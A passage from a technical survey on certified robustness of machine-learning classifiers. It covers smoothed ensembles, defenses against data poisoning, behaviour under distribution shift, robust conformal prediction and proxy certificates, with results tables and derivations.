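For one image, the model predicted that going from one network to 50 would increase the expected radius by 191%, while giving a single network 50 times as many noisy copies would increase it by only 28%. Adding networks changes the vote share itself rather than just improving the estimate of it. The advantage of an ensemble is greatest when the vote is close. When the vote is nearly unanimous, the number of copies limits the radius, and the largest radius CERTIFY can return is the same for an ensemble as for one network.

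### Measured gains

The table compares single networks with ensembles of ten ResNet-110s on CIFAR-10 and of three ResNet-50s on ImageNet. Consistency training penalizes a network for making different predictions for different noisy copies of the same image. The adversarial method comes from Salman and colleagues.

| Dataset and noise | Training | ACR, one network | ACR, ensemble | Gain in ACR | Certified at radius 1, one network | Certified at radius 1, ensemble |
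|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\sigma=0.5$ | Noise | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% | 22.0% | 29.8% |
| CIFAR-10, $\sigma=0.5$ | Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\sigma=0.5$ | Adversarial | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| ImageNet, $\sigma=1$ | Noise | 0.875 | 0.968 | 11% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| ImageNet, $\sigma=1$ | Consistency | 1.022 | 1.108 | 8% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
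| ImageNet, $\sigma=1$ | Adversarial | 1.011 | 1.065 | 5% | 33.8% | 34.0% |

Horváth and colleagues summarize the gains in ACR as 5% to 21% for ensembles of 3 to 10 networks. Some of their results are lower, including the 3% gain in the table and a 1% gain for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=1$. Ensembles help most when the training method leaves the network's answers unstable under noise, because averaging reduces that instability.

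The largest gains far exceed the variation between random seeds. At $\sigma=0.25$, 50 small noise-trained networks had a mean ACR of 0.435, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Ten ensembles, each made of five such networks, had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.0025.

An ensemble of ten networks uses ten times as much computation per noisy copy as a single network, so a fair comparison gives the single network ten times as many copies. With noise training, increasing the number of copies from 100,000 to a million raised the single network's ACR only from 0.535 to 0.552, far below the ensemble's 0.648. With consistency training, the same increase raised it from 0.708 to 0.752, almost the same as the ensemble's 0.756. In that case, the ensemble still certifies more images at every radius up to 1.75, but the single network can now certify images at radius 2, which is impossible with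 100,000 copies.

Several small networks can also replace a large one. At $\sigma=0.5$, an ensemble of five noise-trained ResNet-20s reached an ACR of 0.615 with 79% as many parameters as a single ResNet-110, which scored 0.535. A single ResNet-20 scored 0.534, so extra depth alone added almost nothing here.

Changing the training method can increase the average certified radius (ACR) more than adding networks does, with less computation. Ten noise-trained ResNet-110s took 17.4 hours to train and had an ACR of 0.648. One consistency-trained network took 3.3 hours, had an ACR of 0.708 and was ten times faster to certify.

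The members of an ensemble can also share one classifier. Horváth and colleagues built an ensemble for denoised smoothing from four denoisers and one ordinary classifier. Compared with the best single denoiser, it raised ACR from 0.378 to 0.445 but lowered accuracy at radius zero from 76.4% to 75.2%.

### Cost and adaptive sampling

Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images took 4.1 hours with one ResNet-110 and 41.2 hours with an ensemble of ten, which is about five minutes per image for the ensemble. Horváth and colleagues reduce this time in two ways.

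Adaptive sampling applies when the developer needs to know only whether an image has a certificate at one radius $r$, chosen in advance. Many images need far fewer than 100,000 noisy copies to settle this question. After picking the candidate class as usual, the program works through up to four stages, with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies:

1. Draw new noisy copies and compute a lower bound on the candidate's vote share. If the bound is high enough for radius $r$, issue the certificate.
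2. Otherwise compute an upper bound on the vote share. If even this is too low for radius $r$, give up.
3. If neither bound settles the question, go to the next stage. After the last stage, abstain.

Each stage could issue a false certificate, so each lower bound uses a failure probability of $\alpha/4$, which keeps the total at or below $\alpha$. The last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of 100,000 to offset this stricter requirement. The upper bounds have a separate error probability. If an upper bound is wrong, the program may miss a certificate, but it cannot issue a false one.

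With $\sigma=0.25$ and $r=0.25$, the vote share must be at least $\Phi(1)\approx84.1\%$. At $\alpha=0.001$, 96 agreeing votes out of 100 are enough to prove this, so many images need only the first stage. For $r=0.75$, the required share is $\Phi(3)\approx99.87\%$. Even 1,000 unanimous votes cannot prove that, so the first two stages can only rule images out.

The other way to save time is to stop evaluating networks once the first few agree. For each noisy copy, the program queries the networks in order of their accuracy on held-out images. If the first five choose the same class, it averages their scores and skips the other five. This changes the base classifier slightly, but it is still a fixed function of the noisy image, so the radius theorem applies.

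Together the two methods made certifying the consistency-trained ensemble 67 times faster at radius 0.25 and 10 times faster at radius 0.75, both with $\sigma=0.25$. Certifying the ensemble then takes no longer than certifying one network the standard way. However, adaptive sampling alone made certifying a single network up to 34 times faster, so the ensemble still takes longer when both use it. Adaptive sampling also cannot produce an ACR, because each run only tests whether an input can be certified at one chosen radius.

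### Mixing training methods

Networks trained in different ways might make less similar mistakes. Horváth and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$ with one network each from adversarial training, consistency training and MACER, which directly increases the certified radius of training images. The adversarial and consistency networks had ACRs of 0.542 and 0.546, and their ensemble had an ACR of 0.572. Adding the MACER network, which had an ACR of 0.518, lowered the ensemble's ACR to 0.567.

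Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, study such mixtures further with a method named EsbRS. If no network's margin has a variance above $V$ and no two margins have a covariance above $C$, the average of $k$ networks has a variance of at most

$$C+\frac{V-C}{k}.$$

Mixing training methods can lower $C$, and with it the limit that the variance approaches as $k$ grows. When $V$ and $C$ are defined as the largest variance and covariance, $C$ cannot exceed $V$, because the covariance of two quantities never exceeds the larger of their variances. The harm that the paper warns an ensemble can do if $C$ is larger than $V$ therefore cannot occur. Averaging can still do harm when the networks' variances differ widely. If two uncorrelated networks have variances of 1 and 9, their average has a variance of 2.5, which is higher than that of the steadier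 network alone.

In the experiments, Liu, Hoang and colleagues combined adversarially trained networks with networks trained using AdvMacer, their own method, which is meant to increase the certified radius around adversarially perturbed images. All ensembles in the table have three members.

| Dataset and noise | ACR, three AdvMacer | ACR, three adversarial | ACR, one AdvMacer and two adversarial |
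|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\sigma=0.25$ | 0.583 | 0.576 | 0.572 |
| CIFAR-10, $\sigma=0.5$ | 0.772 | 0.777 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-10, $\sigma=1$ | 0.805 | 0.801 | 0.810 |
| SVHN, $\sigma=0.25$ | 0.582 | 0.578 | 0.577 |
| SVHN, $\sigma=0.5$ | 0.588 | 0.573 | 0.577 |

The mixture beats both uniform ensembles in two of the five settings, by less than 1% each time. Mixing can therefore help, but this is too little evidence to recommend it in general. Each ACR also comes from only 500 test images, and other random seeds might change the ranking.

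Liu, Hoang and colleagues also derive weights for an ensemble of two networks. With variances $V_1$ and $V_2$, covariance $C$ and one rival class, the weight $w$ on the first network should minimize

$$w^2V_1+2w(1-w)C+(1-w)^2V_2.$$

The minimum is at $w=(V_2-C)/(V_1+V_2-2C)$ if this lies between 0 and 1. The paper's formula has the opposite sign in front of $C$ in both the numerator and the denominator. For $V_1=1$, $V_2=4$ and $C=1$, it gives a weight of about 0.71 instead of the correct value, 1.

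On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$, an ensemble with weights computed separately for each image had an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.576, compared with 0.572 for equal weights and 0.554 for one network. The small advantage over equal weights is doubtful because the program that computes the weights uses the image's true label, which isn't available for a new image.

The theorem also may not cover the paper's certificates, because of how the program seems to compute the weights. The theorem allows weights that depend on the input if the program recomputes them for every noisy copy. With the paper's settings, each computation takes about 200 network runs. Repeating that for 100,000 copies would take far longer than the 26.3 seconds the paper reports per certificate, so the program presumably computes the weights once, from the clean image. If so, an attacker who changes the image also changes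 the weights, and therefore the base classifier, and the theorem does not cover such a change.

### What SWEEN guarantees

Using the same weights for every image avoids this problem. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, proposed such a method, SWEEN, before the work of Horváth and colleagues. Let $F_l(x)$ be the list of class probabilities from network $l$, and let the weights $w_l$ be non-negative and add up to 1. Then

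$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sum_l w_lF_l(x+z)\Big]=\sum_l w_l\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[F_l(x+z)\big],$$

so smoothing the weighted average gives the same result as averaging the smoothed networks. The program learns the weights by minimizing the cross-entropy of the weighted average on noisy images, while the networks themselves stay fixed.

Their theory concerns averages over the data distribution $P$. Given enough candidate networks with parameters drawn from a fixed random source, some weighting of them gives an ACR close to the best that any mixture of networks from this source can reach. If a best mixture exists, the required number of candidates grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap to it, so halving the gap can take 16 times as many networks. The result needs a measure that changes gradually with the certified radius, so it covers ACR but not certified accuracy at a fixed radius, which counts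 an image fully or not at all. Another theorem shows that weights learned from finite data come close to the best possible average loss, given enough candidates, training examples and noise samples.

Neither theorem certifies a particular image. They also don't cover a shift in the data, because the average is over the distribution that produced the training data.

In an appendix, Horváth and colleagues go further and argue that SWEEN provides statements about "empirical, distributional robustness" rather than individual certificates, because its analysis does not account for sampling confidence or the need to correct for multiple statistical tests. They therefore leave SWEEN out of their numerical comparisons. "Distributional" here means an average over inputs from $P$, not protection against other distributions.

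Their description fits the theorems but seems too strong for the experiments. Liu, Feng and colleagues report certifying all their results with the algorithms of Cohen and colleagues, using 100,000 noisy copies and $\alpha=0.001$. Once the weights are fixed, the weighted average is an ordinary base classifier. If CERTIFY counts the class that this average ranks highest on each noisy copy, each radius is a valid per-input certificate with the usual failure probability. The certificate needs no correction for the number of networks because it uses only one confidence bound.

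The objection would apply if someone estimated the smoothed scores of six networks separately and then combined the six confidence bounds. All six bounds would have to be correct at once, so each would need a failure probability of $\alpha/6$. The equation above suggests this calculation, but the experiments do not need it.

SWEEN's results are similar to those of Horváth and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$, an ensemble of eight noise-trained ResNet-110s reached an ACR of 0.691, compared with 0.581 for its best member. With MACER training, an ensemble of three small networks reached 0.727 after 33.9 hours of total training, while a single ResNet-110 took 49.4 hours to reach 0.726. On ImageNet at $\sigma=0.5$, an ensemble of three ResNet-50s reached 0.816, compared with 0.727 for its best member.

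SWEEN can also skip networks. For each noisy copy, it queries the networks with the largest weights first and stops when the leading class seems unlikely to change. In an ensemble of six networks at $\sigma=0.5$, this reduced the number of network runs per image from 600,600 to 349,805, and the average certified radius (ACR) fell from 0.680 to 0.672.

The learned weights are probably not the main reason for SWEEN's gains. Horváth and colleagues compared four ways of combining ten networks and found that learned weights gave slightly lower ACRs than equal weights (0.538 versus 0.541 after noise training, and 0.579 versus 0.583 after consistency training). Giving each network a single vote was the worst option in both cases.

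### Voting over separate training data

Ensembles can also certify a prediction against poisoning, in which an attacker adds, removes or alters training examples. Levine and Feizi introduced such a method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020).

The developer divides the training data into $k$ parts and trains one network on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding one example never moves another to a different part. Training has to be deterministic, so that the same part always produces the same network. For a new input, each network predicts a class, and the ensemble outputs the class predicted most often.

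Adding or removing one example affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leader to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leader has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up has $n_B$, fewer than $(n_A-n_B)/2$ additions and removals cannot change the prediction.

Suppose 250 networks give 140 votes to one class, 60 to another and 50 to the remaining classes. The lead is 80, so adding or removing a total of 39 examples cannot change the prediction, but 40 could produce a tie. Altering an example counts as one removal and one addition, because the altered version may belong to a different part.

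This is a per-input certificate, but it covers changes to the training data, not to the input. A tiny perturbation of the image could still change all 250 votes. The certificate has no failure probability because the procedure is deterministic. It also holds however correlated the networks are, because the proof already allows every affected vote to go to the runner-up.

The protection reduces accuracy because each network trains on very little data. Splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 250 parts leaves about 200 for each network. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted training images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10.

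### Ensembles after a data shift

A smoothed ensemble's higher certified accuracy also improves the bounds for small input shifts. For the ten noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks at $\sigma=0.5$, the area bound guarantees 36.7% accuracy for the ensemble and 29.6% for a single network when inputs move by an average of $\varepsilon=0.1$, if the measured percentages are exact. For larger shifts, or for changes such as new weather or a different camera, the evidence consists of test results.

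Most of these tests use deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017. The developer trains the same architecture several times from different random starting points and averages the models' predicted probabilities, without adding noise at test time.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared deep ensembles with other methods on images with increasingly severe corruptions, such as blur. As the corruption increased, every method became less accurate and less well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched how often it was right less closely. Deep ensembles were the most robust overall, and about five members gave most of the benefit. Adjusting a single model's confidence on held-out data worked well without distribution shift but much less well with it.

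Weight averaging avoids the cost of running several networks. It averages the parameters of the networks, not their outputs, so the result is a single network. This usually fails for networks trained from different random starting points, but it can work for networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Wortsman and colleagues average several fine-tuned versions in *Model soups* (2022). Their related method WiSE-FT combines the pretrained parameters $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned ones $\theta_1$:

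$$\theta=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_0+\lambda\,\theta_1,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

The pretrained model was trained on a wide range of images, and fine-tuning can make it less accurate on images unlike the new training data. A value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 can keep much of the benefit of both pretraining and fine-tuning. WiSE-FT improved accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.6 points.

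In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe and colleagues found that an ensemble's accuracy after a distribution shift is about what its accuracy before the shift would predict. A single larger network with the same accuracy before the shift often matched the ensemble's accuracy and calibration after it. Disagreement among the members therefore did not seem to provide extra robustness.

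Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) give a theoretical reason in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They study random-feature regression, a simplified model of neural networks, with more parameters than needed to fit the training data. In this setting, an infinitely large ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, and finite ensembles quickly approach a single model with the same total number of parameters. The proof does not cover the networks used in practice, but its conclusion agrees with the measurements of Abe and colleagues.

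In the smoothing experiments, by contrast, five ResNet-20s clearly beat one larger ResNet-110. These experiments measure stability under strong noise instead of accuracy after a shift, and they increase a network's depth instead of its width, so the two findings can both be true.

### Correlated errors

Suppose that three models each have an error rate of 20% on the new data and that the ensemble takes a majority vote. The ensemble's error rate depends on which inputs the models get wrong:

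| How the errors coincide | Error rate of the vote |
|---|---|
| Independently | 10.4% |
| All three models fail on the same inputs | 20% |
| Exactly two models fail whenever any model does | 30% |

In the last case, the three error rates add up to 60%, and whenever any member errs, exactly two do, so the vote fails on 30% of the inputs. The ensemble is worse than each of its members, and knowing only their individual error rates is not enough to rule this out.

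Averaging probabilities has a somewhat better guarantee. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the loss of the average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the members. This is true for every input and so under every distribution. It also carries over to an ambiguity set:

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}_\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\bar f(X),Y)\big]\;\le\;\frac1k\sum_{l=1}^k\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}_\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f_l(X),Y)\big],$$

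where $\bar f$ is the average of the models $f_1,\dots,f_k$. If every member already has a proved bound $B$, the ensemble has it too. If the members have no such bounds, averaging does not create one, because all their losses may rise together.

An ensemble's worst-group loss can be much lower than its members' if the members do badly on different groups. Suppose one model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 by day and 0.5 by night, while another does the reverse. If the loss is the squared difference between this probability and 1, each model has a worst-group loss of 0.25. Their average gives the true label a probability of 0.7 in both groups, so its worst-group loss is 0.09. If both models gave the true label a probability of 0.5 at night, averaging would leave the worst-group loss at 0.25.

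Networks that differ only in their random seeds often share weaknesses because they learn from the same data. Ten versions of model A would all fail on night photographs, and so would their ensemble. On Waterbirds, every member may learn to rely on the background and so mislabel a waterbird on land.

The variance formula gives the same answer for regression, where $V$ is now the variance of each model's prediction. With $k=10$ and a correlation of $\zeta=0.2$, averaging reduces the variance to 28% of $V$. If the correlation rises to 0.9 on the new data, the variance falls only to 91% of $V$. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the members share on average, whatever the value of $\zeta$.

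Nobody can measure the correlation between models' errors on new data without labels. Disagreement between the models gives only partial information. If two models disagree on 10% of new inputs, at least one is wrong on each of those, so their average error rate is at least 5%. Agreement gives no upper limit on the error rate, because two models that agree on every input may both be wrong on all of them.

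## Guarantees that hold on average over inputs

A developer who has labelled examples from the data a model is used on can limit how often the model fails, but can't control which inputs it fails on. Conformal prediction does this for almost any model by returning a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Several newer methods average over inputs but assume the worst case over perturbations, so their guarantees lie between per-input certificates and distributional bounds.

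### Conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model, $n$ labelled calibration examples that played no part in training, and a permitted failure probability $\alpha$. It has three steps:

1. Give each calibration example a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when the model's output fits the true label badly. One choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to $y$.
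2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold $q$ is the score at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up.
3. For a new input $x$, return every label $y$ with $s(x,y)\le q$.

For example, let $\alpha=0.2$ and let nine calibration images have the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. Since $0.8\times10=8$, $q$ is the eighth-smallest score, 0.60, and the set for a new image contains every label with a probability of at least 0.40. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.50, "dog" 0.45 and "fox" 0.05, the set is {cat, dog}.

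The true label is in the set with probability at least 80%. If the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. The set excludes the true label only if that score ranks ninth or tenth, which has a 20% chance of happening.

This argument requires the ten examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The argument holds for any model, but a poor one produces large sets.

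The coverage guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets and new inputs. If 90% of inputs are daytime photographs and 10% are night photographs, the prediction sets could reach 80% coverage by containing the true label for eight ninths of the daytime photographs and none of the night ones. If the two groups then became equally common, coverage would fall to about 44%.

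### Coverage under attack

An attacker who perturbs the new input breaks exchangeability, because the calibration examples are clean. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) measured coverage on attacked images and found that the ordinary guarantee fails.

Gendler and colleagues proposed a remedy based on smoothing in 2021, which *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes. For scores between 0 and 1, the method averages each score over Gaussian noise and transforms the average:

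$$\tilde s(x,y)=\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_z[s(x+z,y)]\big).$$

By the smoothing theorem, a perturbation of length at most $r$ can raise $\tilde s$ by at most $r/\sigma$. The developer computes the threshold from clean calibration examples and then adds $r/\sigma$. If the clean input's score was below the original threshold, the perturbed input's score is below the new one, so coverage stays at $1-\alpha$ or more. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that Gaussian smoothing preserves exchangeability, so the calibration argument still holds with the added noise.

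Suppose the nine scores above were already averages over noise, with $\sigma=0.5$ and $r=0.25$. The threshold then rises from 0.60 to $\Phi(0.253+0.5)\approx0.77$. A label now needs an average probability of only 0.23, instead of 0.40, to enter the set, so the sets grow.

A program can only estimate the averages from a finite number of noisy copies, and the original method ignored the estimation error. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* corrects for this error, but *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), which uses network verifiers instead, reports that the corrected method often returns trivial sets.

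*One Sample is Enough* avoids the averages altogether. It adds noise once to each calibration input and once to the new input, and treats a missed label as a random event whose probability depends on the input. If noisy copies of the clean input miss the label with probability $p$, noisy copies of a perturbed input miss it with probability at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r/\sigma)$. This function of $p$ is concave, so the average miss rate under attack is at most its value at the average clean miss rate. The developer therefore calibrates at the stricter level

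$$\alpha_r=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-r/\sigma\big).$$

For $\alpha=0.1$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $r=0.25$, this level is 3.7%, and no attack within the radius can raise the average miss rate above 10%.

### Coverage after a distribution shift

The clean data may also change. Aolaritei and colleagues adapt conformal prediction to Lévy–Prokhorov shifts, in which most examples move by at most $r$ and a share $\rho$ can change completely. If the score changes by at most $k$ per unit of distance, the largest threshold that any such shift can require is

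$$\mathrm{Quantile}_{1-\alpha+\rho}(\text{original scores})+kr.$$

The short moves can raise every score by $kr$, so the threshold rises by the same amount. The replaced examples can have arbitrarily high scores, so the threshold must cover a share $1-\alpha+\rho$ of the original examples to still cover $1-\alpha$ after a share of up to $\rho$ is replaced.

In the example with nine images, take $\rho=0.1$ and $kr=0.05$. The position in the ranking rises from eighth to ninth, and the threshold becomes $0.90+0.05=0.95$. The set now contains every label with a probability of at least 5%. If $\rho$ is as large as $\alpha$, only the set of all possible labels keeps the guarantee.

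Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a target of 90% coverage. They added random noise between $-u$ and $u$ to every colour value of the normalized images and replaced a share $p$ of the labels with neighbouring ones, from $u=0.25$ and $p=1\%$ up to $u=1$ and $p=5\%$. Ordinary conformal prediction fell further below the target as the shift grew, while the robust sets kept valid coverage over 30 random splits of the data. The robust sets were about as large as those of another method, based on the Pearson divergence, and much smaller on MNIST. The Pearson method also needed separate tuning for each shift.

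However, the theorem requires a valid value of $k$, and the values estimated from data gave very loose bounds. Aolaritei and colleagues instead used $k=2$ throughout because it was enough in their tests, so the theorem does not guarantee the coverage they measured.

The same is true of Aolaritei and colleagues' results on iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs from automatic cameras. They calibrated on cameras that also appeared in the training data and tested on new ones, with different backgrounds, lighting and animals. Some combinations of the two shift parameters gave 90% coverage with prediction sets of about 7 out of 182 classes. Finding those combinations required labelled photographs from the new cameras, and they leave estimating the parameters to future work.

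If the cause of a shift is observable, a developer can adjust the calibration data to it and keep the extra robustness margin small. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a vehicle or robot moving among agents whose behaviour depends on an observable quantity such as traffic density. A diffusion model generates trajectories for the current density, and the planner uses them to calibrate its safety regions. The robustness margin then only has to cover the difference between generated and real behaviour. In simulations, this planner had fewer safety violations than an earlier one with a fixed calibration set.

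### A proxy for the smoothing certificate

Conformal methods can also control events other than the true label missing from the prediction set. Conformal risk control applies to any bounded loss that never increases as a threshold $\lambda$ becomes stricter, and picks $\lambda$ so that the average loss on a new input is at most $\alpha$. ProxC, the method of *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, uses conformal risk control to replace most of the computation in a smoothing certificate with a simple test.

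The loss is 1 if the test approves an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped, and 0 otherwise. The main version works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ unlabelled images from the distribution in use and run the full smoothing certificate on each.
2. Add noise once to each image and record the probability that the network gives to the predicted class.
3. For each $\lambda$, let $k(\lambda)$ be the number of images that have no certificate but a recorded probability above $\lambda$. Choose the lowest $\lambda$ with $(1+k(\lambda))/(n+1)\le\alpha_r$.
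4. For a new image, choose the class by a vote over 50 noisy copies. Approve the prediction if the probability of this class on one further noisy copy is above $\lambda$.

Only images without a certificate can cause failures, and step 3 limits how often those images pass the test. The stricter level $\alpha_r$ accounts for the attack, as in *One Sample is Enough*. For $\alpha=0.05$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $r=0.14$, $\alpha_r$ is 2.7%, so with 500 calibration images, at most 12 that have no certificate may pass.

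The table gives the results on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 with these settings.

| Method | Guarantee | Inputs approved | False approvals | Model passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing certificate | For each input | 70.06% | – | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | On average | 56.11% | 2.29% | 51 |
| Proxy with fallback | On average | 72.35% | 2.29% | 829 |

The proxy alone uses a fortieth of the computation that smoothing does and approves about four fifths as many inputs. The share of images that are both approved and correctly labelled falls from 56.08% to 48.53%. LipNeXt reaches only 41.2% at this radius with a single pass, but its certificates hold for each input.

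In the fallback version, the program runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. It therefore approves every input that smoothing certifies, plus the proxy's false approvals, which gives $70.06+2.29=72.35$. The average of 829 passes is based on the proxy rejecting 39.9% of inputs, but the approval rate in the table implies 43.9%, which would take about 907 passes. The speedup shrinks as the radius grows, because the proxy rejects more inputs. At $r=0.5$, the fallback is only 1.3 times as fast as smoothing.

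Adaptive sampling also saves computation, and it keeps the guarantee for each input. With $\sigma=0.5$, 80 agreeing votes out of 100 are enough to prove a radius of 0.14. The same ResNet-50 certifies 54.65% of images at radius 0.5, which requires a vote share of at least 84%, so most of these images would get at least 80 votes out of 100. Roughly half of all images could get a certificate that holds for that input with about 150 forward passes, including 50 to choose the class. The paper leaves early stopping to future work, but for small radii it may be a better choice than giving up the guarantee for each input.

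More computation during calibration can also raise the approval rate. One version of ProxC runs the network on 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image, so it can bound the effect of an attack on each image separately. For a larger ImageNet model at $r=0.5$, the rate rose from 37.5% to 49.8%, compared with 68.4% for the full certificate. A new image still takes 51 passes.

The language-model experiments use RoBERTa-base, a small model fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics. The noise deletes random tokens (words or parts of words), and $r$ now counts changed tokens. For $r=1$, the full certificate approved 89.3% of articles and the proxy 70.7%. For $r=3$ the figures were 61.8% and 23.9%, and for $r=5$ they were 14.6% and 4.5%. False approvals stayed at or below 4.5%. The proxy's guarantee is also weaker in that it covers only insertions, while the certificate covers insertions,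 deletions and substitutions.

### What the average conceals

The limit $\alpha$ applies to false approvals as a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. On ImageNet, false approvals were 2.29% of all images but 4.1% of approved ones. On CIFAR-10 at $r=0.12$, they were 2.8% of all images and 6% of approved ones, and among approved images of cats and deer the share was about 12%. False approvals were much more common among images that barely passed the threshold than among those that passed it easily. These figures count an approval as false if the clean image has no certificate, so the share that an attacker could flip may be lower. In an actual attack on CIFAR-10, the average false-approval rate stayed below 5% at every radius tested.

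The rate also depends on which calibration images the developer draws. Across 500 random calibration sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images each, its standard deviation was 0.76 percentage points at $r=0.12$. The guarantee limits the average rate over such draws, so the rate for a single calibration set can exceed $\alpha$.

The attacker may perturb the new image, but the clean image behind it must still come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Suppose the proxy wrongly approves 40% of night photographs and no daytime ones. If 10% of the photographs are taken at night, its overall rate of wrong approvals is 4%, within a limit of 5%, but if half are, the rate is 20%. If at most a share $\rho$ of the inputs has been replaced, the proxy's rate is at most $\alpha+\rho$, so a developer who knows $\rho$ can calibrate at $\alpha-\rho$. The developer can also recalibrate on a few hundred recent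 images, which need certificates but no labels.

### Robustness to most perturbations

Probabilistic robustness relaxes the worst case over perturbations instead of the guarantee for each input. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, require a model to withstand most perturbations of an input, not all of them. For a chosen distribution of perturbations, such as uniform within a ball of radius $r$, and a tolerated share $\beta$, the condition is

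$$\Pr_\delta\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)\ge1-\beta.$$

Robey and colleagues' training method minimizes the conditional value at risk for each example, which is the average loss over the worst fraction $\beta$ of its perturbations. With $\beta=1$, this is the average loss under random perturbations, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it approaches the loss in adversarial training. They report a good balance between average and worst-case performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with much less computation than adversarial training.

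In high dimensions, a classifier can withstand almost all perturbations of a given length and still fail on a much shorter one. Take a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values that lies 0.1 from a flat decision boundary. A random perturbation of length up to 1 typically moves the image about $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.018$ towards or away from the boundary. Fewer than one in ten million random perturbations would cross it, but an attacker who knows the direction can cross it with a perturbation of length just over 0.1.

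This helps to explain why probabilistic robustness reduces accuracy so little. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes a later version of the work, states that in high-dimensional settings the best probabilistically robust classifier is as accurate on clean data as the best classifier of any kind. Probabilistically robust learning also needs no more training examples than ordinary learning, whereas adversarial learning can need arbitrarily many. The same geometry means that probabilistic robustness gives almost no protection against an attacker, so it is better suited to sensor noise and other disturbances that nobody chooses.

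A developer can check the condition for one input by sampling. If none of 10,000 random perturbations changes the model's correct prediction, then with 99.9% confidence at most 0.07% of all perturbations do. Randomized smoothing also counts predictions on random perturbations, but its theorem covers every perturbation within the radius.

*Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) applies this relaxation to prediction sets. Its sets only have to cover the true label under most perturbations, so they can be smaller than those of Gendler and colleagues.

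### Probably approximately global certification

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) relate a model's confidence to its robustness over the whole data distribution in *Probably approximately global robustness certification*. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, their guarantee is that, with high probability, if the model's confidence on an input exceeds a stated level, the input's robust radius is above a stated minimum.

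Suppose a developer fixes a model-confidence threshold of 95% and a radius of 0.5, then runs an exact verifier on 10,000 random inputs. If every input above the threshold is robust at that radius, then with 99.9% statistical confidence, at most 0.07% of all inputs are above the threshold but not robust. The guarantee is "probable" because the sample might be unrepresentative, and "approximate" because it allows a small share of exceptions.

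The result applies to inputs drawn from the distribution, not to images that an attacker has altered. The attacker may have found a point where the model is confidently wrong, so high confidence on a received image does not show that the image is safe. ProxC accounts for this by defining failure in terms of both the received image and the clean original.

### Types of guarantee compared

In the table, "random" covers every quantity over which a guarantee takes an average or a failure probability. The last column gives the assumption most likely to fail first in practice.

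| Guarantee | What is random | What is worst-case | Assumption likely to fail first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing certificate | The noise used to certify | Every perturbation of this input up to $r$ | Real changes to the input are no larger than $r$ |
| Deterministic certificate | Nothing | Every perturbation of this input up to $r$ | The same limit on size, or exact arithmetic if an attacker supplied the weights |
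| Wasserstein bound on average loss | The data sample and the inputs | Every distribution within $\varepsilon$ | The shift is no larger than $\varepsilon$ and leaves labels unchanged |
| Conformal prediction | The calibration set and the new input | Nothing | New inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data |
| Conformal prediction with smoothing | The calibration set, the clean input and the noise | Every perturbation up to $r$ | Clean inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data |
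| Conformal prediction under Lévy–Prokhorov shifts | The calibration set and the new input | Every shift within the limits $r$ and $\rho$ | The chosen $r$, $\rho$ and $k$ are large enough |
| ProxC | The calibration set, the clean input and the noise | Every perturbation up to $r$ | Clean inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data |
| Probabilistic robustness | The perturbation | Nothing | Nobody chooses the perturbation deliberately |
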